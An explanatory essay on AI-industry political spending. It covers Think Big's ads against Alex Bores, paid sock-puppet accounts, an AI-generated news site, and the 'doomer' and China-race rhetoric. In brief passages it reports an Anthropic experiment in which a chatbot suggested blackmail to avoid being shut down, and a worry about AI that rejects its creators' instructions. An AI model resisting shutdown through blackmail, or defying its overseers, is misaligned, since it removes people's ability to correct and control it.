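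Sacks has fears about AI himself. In remarks circulating on December 1, he said his "biggest worry" was a company training a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, free to reject instructions from humans, including its creator. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein" and blamed Anthropic for it. A model rejecting its creator's instructions is close to what California's legislators meant by "loss of control" in SB 53.

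## Super PAC advertising against Alex Bores

Leading the Future was trying to keep Alex Bores out of Congress while David Sacks was blaming rich donors for the public's fear of AI. Think Big, the network's affiliate for Democratic primaries, spent more than $8 million against Bores before the vote in Manhattan on June 23, 2026. Voters saw the campaign on television, on their phones and in the mail. Its messages mostly differed from what the network told reporters.

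### The announcement and the first ad

On November 16, 2025, a caller told Bores that an AI super PAC had named him its top enemy, according to his article *Alex Bores* in The Nation (Bores, 2026). The next day, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that opposes the big technology companies, applauded him for becoming the first target and predicted that the attacks would help his reputation as an "AI Safety Champion".

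Vlasto, who used to work for the Democrats Andrew Cuomo and Chuck Schumer, runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a co-founder of the Republican firm Targeted Victory. They accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back AI jobs across the country, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Earlier in 2025 they had described decels, without using the word, when they told the Wall Street Journal about a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment".

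Their first ad ran in December and cost $118,350. Its slogan, "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress", is quoted in a Washington Post article that the Institute for Family Studies reprinted as *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025). Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes more of the script, in which Think Big claimed that Bores "wants Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and that his bill would create a patchwork of state rules, eliminate jobs in New York and "fail to keep people safe". The ad also said he was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" and asked whether that was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids".

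Think Big told viewers that Bores would do a bad job on safety, whereas calling him a doomer would have meant complaining that he worried about it too much. The line about Bankman-Fried was a claim about affiliation and echoed Sacks's charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But the script the Post quoted doesn't mention effective altruism or anyone's beliefs about AI, so most viewers probably understood only that a criminal's money was behind Bores.

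### The Palantir ad and Vlasto's statement

In late January Think Big spent $326,000 on a second ad, for television and digital platforms. It was about Bores's former employer, Palantir, and its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Think Big claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations", City & State reported.

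Bores disputed this, saying that he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and had declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. His name is on a 2018 patent for a database system, but his campaign said Palantir had used the software to help the Justice Department read data on big banks' loans. Over the weekend his campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and television stations, alleging "false and defamatory statements". It also complained that Think Big had bought the airtime so late on Friday that stations couldn't pull the ad before Monday.

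Palantir had a contract with ICE while Bores worked there. This alone supports the claim that he worked for a company that profited from deportations, but not the stronger claim that he built the technology for them. Wimbish, a writer at The American Prospect, reported that Bores ended his five years at Palantir leading its work with the federal government, so it was fair to ask how close he had been to the ICE contract. She also wrote that he had reportedly never worked on it. Bores says he left over the company's work with ICE, but City & State noted that the controversy had begun well before he left, which weakens his account.

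A cease-and-desist letter is only a demand and doesn't show that an ad is false. Speaking generally, Democratic strategist Lupe Todd-Medina told City & State that campaigns send such letters when they think an ad has gone past gamesmanship into "outright lying". Think Big kept the ad running.

Vlasto referred to Bores's "doomer supporters" in his reply to the letter. He began by accusing Bores of hypocrisy, saying that Bores had spent years "working inside the very systems he attacks". In the sentence about doomers, he also accused Bores of playing political games with economic and national security, and of handing AI to "Albany bureaucrats" instead of pursuing "serious, national solutions". The rest of the statement listed what Bores should disclose about Palantir: how long he had worked there, what he had worked on, whether ICE had used it, which agencies and clients were involved, and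 how much he had earned.

Vlasto asked whether ICE had used Bores's work, although Think Big had already told viewers in its ad that ICE had used it. The question may have been rhetorical, but Vlasto offered no proof of the ad's claim when he asked it.

The sentence about doomers in the statement to reporters closely follows the December ad. Both criticize "Albany bureaucrats" and explain Bores's bill by pointing to his backers. The ad described these backers as groups funded by a convicted felon, while the statement called them doomers.

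Reporters also asked Vlasto why a network with money from Palantir's Joe Lonsdale was attacking Bores for having worked at the company. Vlasto said Lonsdale had given to the Republican committee, American Mission, not to Think Big. City & State called this "a technical distinction".

### What the mailers said

By March, Think Big was telling voters in a mailer that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried, that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress", and that voters should "do better than Bores". MEXC's *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, a copy of an article from the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, reproduces the wording.

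CoinDesk confirmed the amounts in state election filings. Bores was one of only two state-level candidates in New York who had help from a PAC tied to Bankman-Fried, so Think Big had a factual basis for mentioning this support. But the support came in the 2022 elections, about three years before the legislature passed the RAISE Act. In the same period, 196 members of Congress, more than a third of the total, had support from Bankman-Fried or other FTX executives, and few people would call all of them doomers. The phrase "are bankrolling" refers to 2026, and the earlier filings are not evidence of funding in that year.

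The Bores campaign implied that other mailers used the vocabulary of the AI debate. In a mocking account of the ads, it said the super PAC had taken grievances from "tech Twitter" and mailed them "on glossy paper" to people who had never heard the word "doomer". It also said the PAC had tried out phrases like "effective accelerationism" on Upper East Side Democrats.

This is weak evidence that any mailer used the label. The campaign had an interest in making its opponent look strange, quoted no mailer, and did not explicitly say that "doomer" appeared in print. It would also be odd to accuse Bores of effective accelerationism, since its supporters oppose bills like his. The campaign may have meant effective altruism or been joking. The mailer CoinDesk described relied on Bankman-Fried's name. The Verge (2026) reported that voters were receiving mailers and ads that highlighted the RAISE Act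 and described Bores as anti-AI and pro-regulation, which is closer to calling him a decel than a doomer.

Federal records show that Think Big paid for mail, but not what was printed on it. Committees must promptly report money they spend for or against a candidate. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) of June 10, signed by Vlasto, lists $244,444 for cable and streaming ads against Bores, $23,333 for digital ads and $7,889 for television. The next day Think Big reported another $81,618 for direct mail. Mail made up a little under a quarter of the spending against him in those two reports, though two days in June can't show how Think Big divided its money over the whole campaign.

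### The messages compared

The table below relies on the words that journalists quoted or described, and a complete ad or mailer may have contained more.

| Channel | Message about Bores | "Doomer" | Effective altruism | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, December | "Albany bureaucrats"; groups funded by a "convicted felon" | No | Only through Bankman-Fried | Yes, as something he would handle badly |
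| Television and digital, January | "building and selling the tech for ICE" | No | No | No |
| Television, June | "bought and sold" by corporate interests | No | No | No |
| Mail, March | "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores" | No | Only through Bankman-Fried | No |
| Other mail | Anti-AI and pro-regulation; author of the RAISE Act | The Bores campaign implied it | Unclear | Through the RAISE Act |
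| Statement to reporters, November or December | "ideological and politically motivated legislation" | No | No | Through the RAISE Act |
| Statement to reporters, January | "ideologically motivated doomer supporters" | Yes | No | Through the RAISE Act |
| Statement to reporters, March | Bankman-Fried's "sordid political network" | No | Only through Bankman-Fried | No |
| Statement to reporters, June | "dark-money super PACs" were propping up his campaign | No | No | The network denied opposing regulation |
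| Social media | Critics tied the network to an account called "Jonathan Doomer", which posed as an AI safety extremist | As a false name, not a description of Bores | No | Yes |

On this evidence, Think Big's television ads attacked Bores over Palantir and corruption, except for the December ad, which was mostly about AI regulation. The "doomer" label appeared in a statement to the press. Some of Bores's supporters said the super PAC's ads avoided AI because the group's position on it was so unpopular, but the ads began with AI and seem to have turned to Palantir about a month later.

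In television ads in December and mailers in March, Think Big argued that suspicious people were behind Bores. It did not use the word "doomer" or name the movement.

By June its message had almost reversed. Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*, reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate on June 4 were about Bores. In the first, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. A politician could in theory serve both AI pessimists and corporations, and Anthropic's money gave the claim some basis. But someone who knew Bores only from this ad would have thought he was too friendly to business.

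### Why voters and reporters heard different things

Nobody at Leading the Future seems to have publicly explained why "doomer" appeared in one place and not another. The simplest explanation is that the word would have puzzled or annoyed voters. In a Gallup poll cited by NOTUS, 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant developing AI more slowly. A viewer who agreed might have taken "doomer" as a reason to like Bores. Brad Carson of Public First Action told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public opinion than $100 million and 15%.

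ICE was a better subject for an attack in a district this Democratic. Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and Micah Lasher, another Assembly member in the race, joined the protests there on the weekend Bores's letter went out. City & State wrote that tying a candidate to ICE could be a potent attack, and Think Big could make it without defending any view about AI.

The spending against Bores was also a message to other politicians. Vlasto told the Washington Post that Bores was the first target but "not the last", and the Post wrote that defeating candidates like him could warn others against opposing the industry. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) traced this approach to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown and $10 million against Katie Porter. Such a warning works even if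 the ads are about something else, as long as other legislators know why the money was spent. They could learn the reason from the network's statements to reporters, which would explain why it kept attacking the RAISE Act in those statements while its ads were about deportations.

The network's opponents tried to use this gap against it. Adam Green helped unions and progressive organizations set up Guardrails Action to lobby against the AI industry. He told Wimbish he wanted to tell voters that the people running ads about their health care "don't care about your health care". He aimed to "turn their volume from an asset to a liability". Piper thought Fairshake had succeeded because most voters paid little attention to cryptocurrency, but that they were beginning to care intensely about AI.

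Leading the Future opposed the original RAISE Act and accepted the amended version, but kept describing Bores's views as extreme, according to Newsday. In a June statement published in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, it called any claim that it opposed regulation "flat wrong". Having said this, the network can't easily call everyone who supports regulation a "doomer", so the word has to refer to someone's beliefs or friends.

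### The money on each side

Groups supporting Bores eventually spent more than twice as much as Think Big. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of Public First Action, put $450,000 into the race in February, when Think Big had already spent $1.1 million. By mid-April, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent only slightly more, nearly $470,000, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Most of the PAC's spending therefore came in the last ten weeks.

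Three other committees joined in. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple and an investor in Anthropic, created You Can Push Back. Dream NYC began with a very large donation from one Anthropic employee, according to *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026). The Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC allied with Green's group, entered in the last two weeks with $250,000 for two ads accusing "AI oligarchs" of trying to buy the seat. Its founders wanted an alternative to both sets of billionaires.

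Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles federal records, gives totals for early June, but they were probably out of date. It listed $1.9 million for Larsen's committee at about the time Lasher was citing $3.5 million.

| Date | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | About $445,000 | None reported | City & State |
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 | Bloomberg Government |
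| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million | Transformer |
| Mid-June | $7.6 million | Over $10 million from groups with Anthropic money; $3.5 million from Larsen | Wimbish |
| June 23 | $8.15 million | $19.4 million | Nguyen |

Think Big's filings support the later figures. Its June 11 report lists $6,552,670 in spending against Bores since January, which doesn't include the December ad. The public radio station WYSU (2026) later reported more than $29 million in AI and technology money on both sides. The headline of Bores's article in The Nation put the effort against him at $10 million. His campaign said Leading the Future had pledged that amount, but Think Big is reported to have spent nearly $2 million less by primary day.

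Leading the Future complained in June that five "dark-money super PACs" were propping up Bores's campaign. It had a point about Public First Action, which the law doesn't require to name its donors. Anthropic's $20 million donation to the group in February was public, but the sources of its other funding were less clear.

Bores's rivals criticized him over the same money. At the June debate, Lasher said that Bores was telling voters "half the story" by leaving out Anthropic and Larsen, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, called Bores's plans for regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies. By law, Bores couldn't coordinate with the committees that backed him, so their spending is poor evidence that he took their instructions. The earlier money from Bankman-Fried's network is also poor evidence of this, to the extent that a PAC spent it independently.

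Direct donations are a somewhat better measure of affiliation because a candidate can refuse them. Transformer's tracker lists $186,000 to Bores from Anthropic employees, $73,800 from people at Google, and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was funding the campaign against him. The OpenAI donations make the Anthropic donations weaker evidence that Bores is a tool of AI pessimists.

### The primary

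Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Schlossberg finished a distant third, according to Fortune (2026). The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decided who would hold the seat.

Both sides of the AI fight had reasons to be disappointed. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, argued that Public First Action had failed to win the bragging rights it wanted. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Asked about Bores's loss for Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Vlasto said only that his group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that Leading the Future knew it hadn't caused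 the result.

None of this shows how the ads affected the race. Bores probably gained from the publicity. The Democratic strategist Lis Smith told Nguyen that he "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies targeted him. But as he rose in the polls, he was also campaigning and, toward the end, benefiting from millions of dollars in friendly ads. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg's super PAC supported him. When The New Yorker informally canvassed the district, voters were just as concerned about affordability, Israel, Trump and the direction of their party.

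The result is also weak evidence that voters rejected a supposed doomer. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, wanted a moratorium on new data centers, and pledged after his victory to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Judged by his policy positions, he was as much a doomer as Bores. Yet Transformer's tracker listed no AI super PAC spending for or against Lasher.

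## Hidden online accounts and the link to political violence

Think Big did not use the word "doomer" in its television ads, but a vendor for its sister organization, Build American AI, ran an X account with the word in its name. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, admitted in June 2026 that the vendor was behind several anonymous accounts. One mocked AI safety advocates. Another posed as an advocate's account and posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home.

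### Two accounts that argued with each other

Taylor Lorenz is a journalist who covers influencers and politics, and Tyler Johnston works at the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. They reported in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* that an account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared on X in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its articles of incorporation in Nevada. (A sock puppet is an account that someone runs under a false identity.) The account first posted generic jokes about dating. In October, around the time Build American AI began campaigning in public, it started posting about AI and arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", supposedly a man who had quit his job to warn people about the technology. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

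The newsletter Obsolete reproduced the investigation's description of his posts, in which he called supporters of AI "assimilated", claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away, and compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects and wears their body parts as armor. He also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the air conditioning in their data centers. The picture of the rifle came with the words "we don't call 911".

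The dates alone wouldn't prove much, since people often open new accounts on X. The shared starting day is better evidence, but it mainly suggests that the same people ran both accounts, not that Build American AI paid them. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* added that hardly anyone outside Leading the Future's circle was spreading the network's posts, and that the people spreading them included Josh Vlasto and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. If so, both men had seen some of the material and liked it enough to share it. That doesn't show that either of them commissioned it, and it matters which posts they shared, because a crude joke about doomers is different from a picture of a rifle.

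Build American AI's admission is much stronger evidence. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the group admitted in early June that one of its "outside vendor[s]" was behind multiple accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project had exposed. It is still unclear who at the network knew what the vendor was posting.

Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, may have made that question harder for his employers when he denied that OpenAI had a say. He told Transformer that Vlasto and Zac Moffatt alone made all decisions about "candidates, policy or operations". That makes them responsible for how the network's contractors behave, even if neither man ever read a post by Jonathan Doomer. Lorenz had also reported that the agency running a paid influencer video campaign about China said it answered directly to Vlasto. The outside vendor behind the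 sock puppets may have had more freedom than that agency, but it wasn't necessarily unsupervised.

The link to OpenAI is weaker. On June 1, days before the admission, the company published a post saying that groups advocating on AI should not use astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one. It also said it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. But Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had texted Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Hunt and OpenAI denied this. Leamer may have been thinking of the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity.

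### A news site with AI reporters

In February 2026 PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, received an email from a Michael Chen. He said he was a journalist at The Wire by Acutus and wanted a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. In April Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode about an AI bill in Tennessee. That email was odd, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), because Chen already had a title for an article he supposedly hadn't written, asked loaded questions, and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston.

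Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that Chen was probably software. The site had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming a single reporter or editor. Johnston ran them through an AI detector, which flagged 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's code also suggested automation. Its public files included a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. The site's records also showed that its automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision and that somebody had published them anyway.

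About 15% of the articles were about AI. Acutus used them to criticize Anthropic and both Democratic and Republican states that regulate AI. Johnston thought more than a third of all the site's articles read like paid advocacy, for clients including drug companies, the cryptocurrency lobby and Republican Senate candidates. That mix makes it unlikely that Leading the Future built the site for its own use.

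Johnston connected Leading the Future to Acutus through a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs. He found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or retweeted two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes as an expert, and Novus listed Targeted Victory, Moffatt's consulting firm, as a client. These connections show how Leading the Future could have reached the site, but not that it paid for anything. Johnston wrote that the super PAC "may be" using Acutus.

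Leading the Future's answer, which Obsolete quotes, confirmed part of this. "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article," the network wrote, adding that a third-party vendor appeared to have used it "without our knowledge" and no longer worked for the network. So a contractor probably did use the site while working for Leading the Future. Only the network's own word supports the claim that its leaders didn't know. That explanation was believable in the spring, but less so after Build American AI gave a similar one for the sock puppets within weeks. PauseAI claimed that the site's ownership appeared to trace back to OpenAI. That goes beyond the evidence, because a client list doesn't show who owns a website.

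Acutus seems to have had few human readers. One commenter on Johnston's article called the site deceptive but "largely inconsequential". Its operators may have wanted to reach AI models, since they added files that help models find and read the articles. A chatbot could repeat the site's claims to people who had never heard of it, though Johnston didn't report any chatbot doing so.

Acutus could still hurt the people it wrote about. John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who also runs a video production firm, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named the firm's clients and said it had asked each whether they intended to keep working with him. It also reported that an adviser to his nonprofit "did not denounce the calls for violence". As Johnston describes it, Sherman's remark was a prediction and not a call for violence.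 It was still reckless, because a listener who thinks he understands the risks could take it as a suggestion.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The criminal complaint, as summarized in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, alleges that a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house early on April 10, 2026, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. Prosecutors still have to prove these accusations.

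Fortune (2026) reported that comments on PauseAI's Discord chat server had been linked to the suspect, Moreno-Gama. One comment, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that he had joined the server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none with "explicit calls to violence". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's co-written book about how a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

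If he wrote these posts, he was probably a doomer in the belief sense. The posts are much weaker evidence of why he would attack a house. Many people on that server presumably thought it was time to act, by which they meant calling a legislator. He also wasn't a very active member, with 34 messages in two years, or about one every three weeks.

The Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry insiders who blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Lorenz and Johnston wrote that people associated with Leading the Future had done the same. Acutus condemned PauseAI and, by PauseAI's account, portrayed safety advocates as engaging in "anti-technology extremism".

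In PauseAI's defense, Holly Elmore, one of its leaders, told Fortune that when the attack occurred she had been on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. This is a good answer to the claim that the group organizes violence, but it doesn't address the subtler charge that a peaceful group can frighten one of its followers into violence.

A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who supported a data center project, and left a note that read "no data centers". People oppose data centers for many reasons, such as electricity bills and water use, and nothing in the note suggests a fear of extinction. It would therefore be a mistake to blame doomers for violence over AI in general, even if the accusation is right about Altman's attacker.

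### Whether talk of extinction incites violence

The argument is that warnings of AI catastrophe can lead to violence even when nobody calls for it. Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone, including his family, could decide that attacking an executive is self-defense. If millions of people hear that the world is about to end, one of them might draw that conclusion even if the speaker sincerely opposes violence.

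Some advocates also choose the most frightening words they can. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told content creators in Berkeley about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and then 10 million people watched it. Spartz wasn't advocating violence, but someone who tests which word alarms people most can't easily claim to be just passing on the research.

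Still, the belief that AI could kill everyone doesn't imply that violence is justified. Burning down Altman's house wouldn't stop OpenAI, let alone its competitors, and it would discredit the people asking for a law. Nor would a rule against voicing the belief have spared Altman, who signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. If the danger is real, the public needs to hear about it, and some listeners will be frightened however carefully advocates speak. Advocates can reasonably be expected to condemn violence and avoid exaggerating their confidence. Whether their forecast is correct doesn't depend on whether an arsonist believes it.

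Even so, the attack gave "doomer" a harsher meaning. Until then, opponents who used the word mostly meant that someone was wrong about AI or associated with people who were. After Lehane and others blamed doomers for a firebombing, it could also imply that the person was dangerous. When Vlasto mentioned Bores's "doomer supporters" in January, he was accusing them of ideology. A voter who read the same phrase in May might have thought of the man with the Molotov cocktail, although Bores had done nothing in the meantime to justify the association.

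Calling someone dangerous also requires different evidence. The accuser would need to show that the person has praised or excused violence, or keeps working with people who do. A high P(doom) isn't enough, because nearly everyone who has one is peaceful.

### The invented extremist

Readers who came across Jonathan Doomer's posts in April could have taken them as proof that AI safety advocates threaten people with guns, but Doomer was fictional, and a vendor paid by the advocates' opponents wrote his posts. The vendor also wrote both sides of his quarrel with "Doomers are dumb", so it could decide how menacing or foolish he looked. PauseAI can't reason with him or expel him, as it could a real member who posted a picture of a rifle.

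The Tech Oversight Project called the posts "false-flag calls for violence". "False-flag" is fair, but "calls for violence" is too strong for the posts that Obsolete reproduced. "We don't call 911" is a slogan from signs warning burglars that the homeowner has a gun. It is threatening, but it doesn't tell anyone to attack an AI executive. The story about dryer lint sounds like a joke, and the vendor may have meant the whole account as parody. But parody works only if readers recognize it, and this account appeared on a platform where real people also say the apocalypse is a year away.

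Jonathan Doomer was invented, but exposing him doesn't show that the movement has no real extremists. PauseAI itself confirmed that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had been on its server. Any estimate of how violent the movement is should be based on real cases like his and how many there are.

There is no evidence that the suspect ever saw the account. It mainly damages the credibility of people at Leading the Future who blamed doomers' language for the attack, because their own network's vendor had been publishing similar language. Lehane also blamed the doomers, but nothing suggests that he knew about Jonathan Doomer when he did. He advised on setting up Leading the Future but says he is no longer involved. He has since said that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

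## The argument that "doomers" hand the AI lead to China

Some opponents of AI regulation also accuse "doomers" of helping China. They rarely set out the whole argument, but its usual parts fit together like this:

1. Safety rules slow American AI developers down.
2. The delay is long enough to affect who leads in AI.
3. China will not slow down.
4. Losing the lead to China would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.
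5. Therefore, people who support the rules serve China, whether they know it or not.

The word "doomer" mainly affects how listeners compare harms. The argument weighs the loss of America's lead against the harm a rule would prevent, and a listener who thinks doomers made up that harm will estimate it at zero. Almost any damage to America's position then seems too great. But the label doesn't show how long a company needs to comply with a law, what Chinese laboratories will do, or how bad it would be to come second. Those claims need separate evidence.

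The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because a rule can incidentally help a rival without its author working for that rival. A strict American pollution limit, for example, might help a foreign steelmaker. The phrase "whether they know it or not" lets a speaker hint at disloyalty without having to give evidence of it.

### Who makes the argument

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan each made part of this argument in October 2025, while both were White House advisers. Sacks said that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise "to basically beat us in AI", and Krishnan warned that too much regulation could cede the field to China, Nolan reported. The claim that China won't slow down often comes without evidence. For example, TechRadar's *I don’t like it when doomers are out scaring people* asserts it without support and adds that China would probably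 pay even less attention to safety.

The Dossier came closest to the full argument in September 2026. It accused "doomers" of wanting "unilateral disarmament" and of being ready to surrender American sovereignty to international committees and Chinese officials. But it also complained that they wanted a global agreement that included China, which wouldn't be unilateral because it would bind both countries. A stronger objection would have been that American companies might slow down first and then find that China never joined. In Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, coordination with China comes last.

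In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage by painting "a doomer narrative", according to Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*. Two months later he told Stratechery that he had been surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated into Washington D.C." (*An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, 2026). He feared that the United States would repeat Europe's mistake in the last industrial revolution. By his account, Europeans invented much of the technology and Americans made better use of it.

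Huang agrees with Sacks about doomers but is much less alarmed about China. He mostly worried that frightened Americans wouldn't use AI. That is different from worrying that safety laws will delay the companies that build it, since a rule that makes OpenAI publish its safety plans does little to stop a factory from buying its software. Huang also doesn't seem to accept that there is a lead to lose permanently. In July he dismissed the idea of "a race with an endpoint", according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). Kimi is a Chinese model that anyone can download. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang called such models "excellent" and wanted Americans to embrace them.

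### The influencer campaign

Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, promoted the fear of China to people who don't follow AI policy. In May 2026 WIRED published Taylor Lorenz's report "A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat". Lorenz had firsthand knowledge of the campaign because it had tried to hire her.

In the first of the campaign's two phases, lifestyle influencers praised American AI in ordinary posts about their families and routines. Uche Madson, who makes videos about motherhood, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI was important for innovation and jobs. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, described how AI kept her organized. Both marked their posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser, according to the extracts in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir,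 Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). A third influencer, Melissa Strahle, had 1.4 million followers. Her April 1 post was later edited to say that she was proud to work with Build American AI, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*.

The second phase was about China. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress as a threat. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told Lorenz that the client wanted the videos to include "why beating China is so important". In a sample script, the speaker said she had just learned that China was trying hard to beat the United States in AI. She said that if China succeeded, it might get personal data from her and her children and take American jobs. The script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I’m Team USA!!!"

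Build American AI had started with left-leaning women who posted about family and lifestyle. According to its briefing document, it now also wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who posted about lifestyle. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that some creators turned the work down because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China and with using lifestyle posts for politics.

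OpenAI and Palantir both denied funding the campaign. A spokesman replying to WIRED referred to "dark money doomer groups". Dark money is political spending by groups that don't reveal their donors, and WIRED's headline had used the term for the campaign. An influencer should still name her sponsor even if some safety groups hide their donors.

A paid message can still be true, and competition with China is real, but the reasons in the script are poor. Whether China gets a family's data depends largely on which apps the family uses, and an American model could replace an American worker as easily as a Chinese model could. The sample lines that WIRED published don't mention doomers or any bill. They present losing the race as something to fear, which may make viewers readier to believe a politician who says a safety law will lose it.

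The campaign was also useful to the Chinese government. In June, People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) cited Lorenz's report as evidence that Americans were exaggerating the threat from Chinese AI. If people can serve China without knowing it, Build American AI arguably did so by paying for a campaign that Chinese state media could present as propaganda.

### The 83% and 39% poll

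In a November 10, 2025 post reproduced by MEXC, Sacks wrote that 83% of people in China saw AI products and services as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States. He blamed the gap on his opponents: "This is what those EA billionaires bought with their propaganda money."

The figures are real and come from an online survey by the polling company Ipsos (2024) of 23,685 adults in 32 countries, conducted between April 19 and May 3, about 18 months before Sacks's post. Respondents said whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The statement doesn't mention extinction, so people could disagree with it because a customer service chatbot had annoyed them, as well as because they had read Yudkowsky.

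Ipsos didn't ask where people got their opinions, so the survey can't show that donors changed them. Results from other countries make Sacks's explanation less likely. The figure was 40% in Canada, 38% in Belgium and 36% in the Netherlands, all countries where the donors Sacks had in mind had less obvious reason to spend money. Ipsos also found an ordinary reason for Americans to be wary. Only 33% of them trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 66% of people in China.

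The trend also fits poorly with Sacks's argument. The American figure was 35% in 2022, 37% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings and the extinction statement appeared during those years, so if anyone was paying for pessimism about AI products, it was not reducing the share of people who liked them. Sacks could reply that the figure would have risen faster without the propaganda. According to Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025), which reprinted the Ipsos results, it rose by 8 points in Canada and Britain and by 10 in France and Germany over the same two years. These larger increases are consistent with his theory, but also with many others.

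### Whether China is behind the opposition

Some people who distrust AI's critics suspect China of funding the opposition directly. The investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast that it was starting to seem as if there "might be a CCP-funded campaign" against data centers, referring to the Chinese Communist Party. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reported that this theory was spreading among wealthy investors "despite a lack of evidence".

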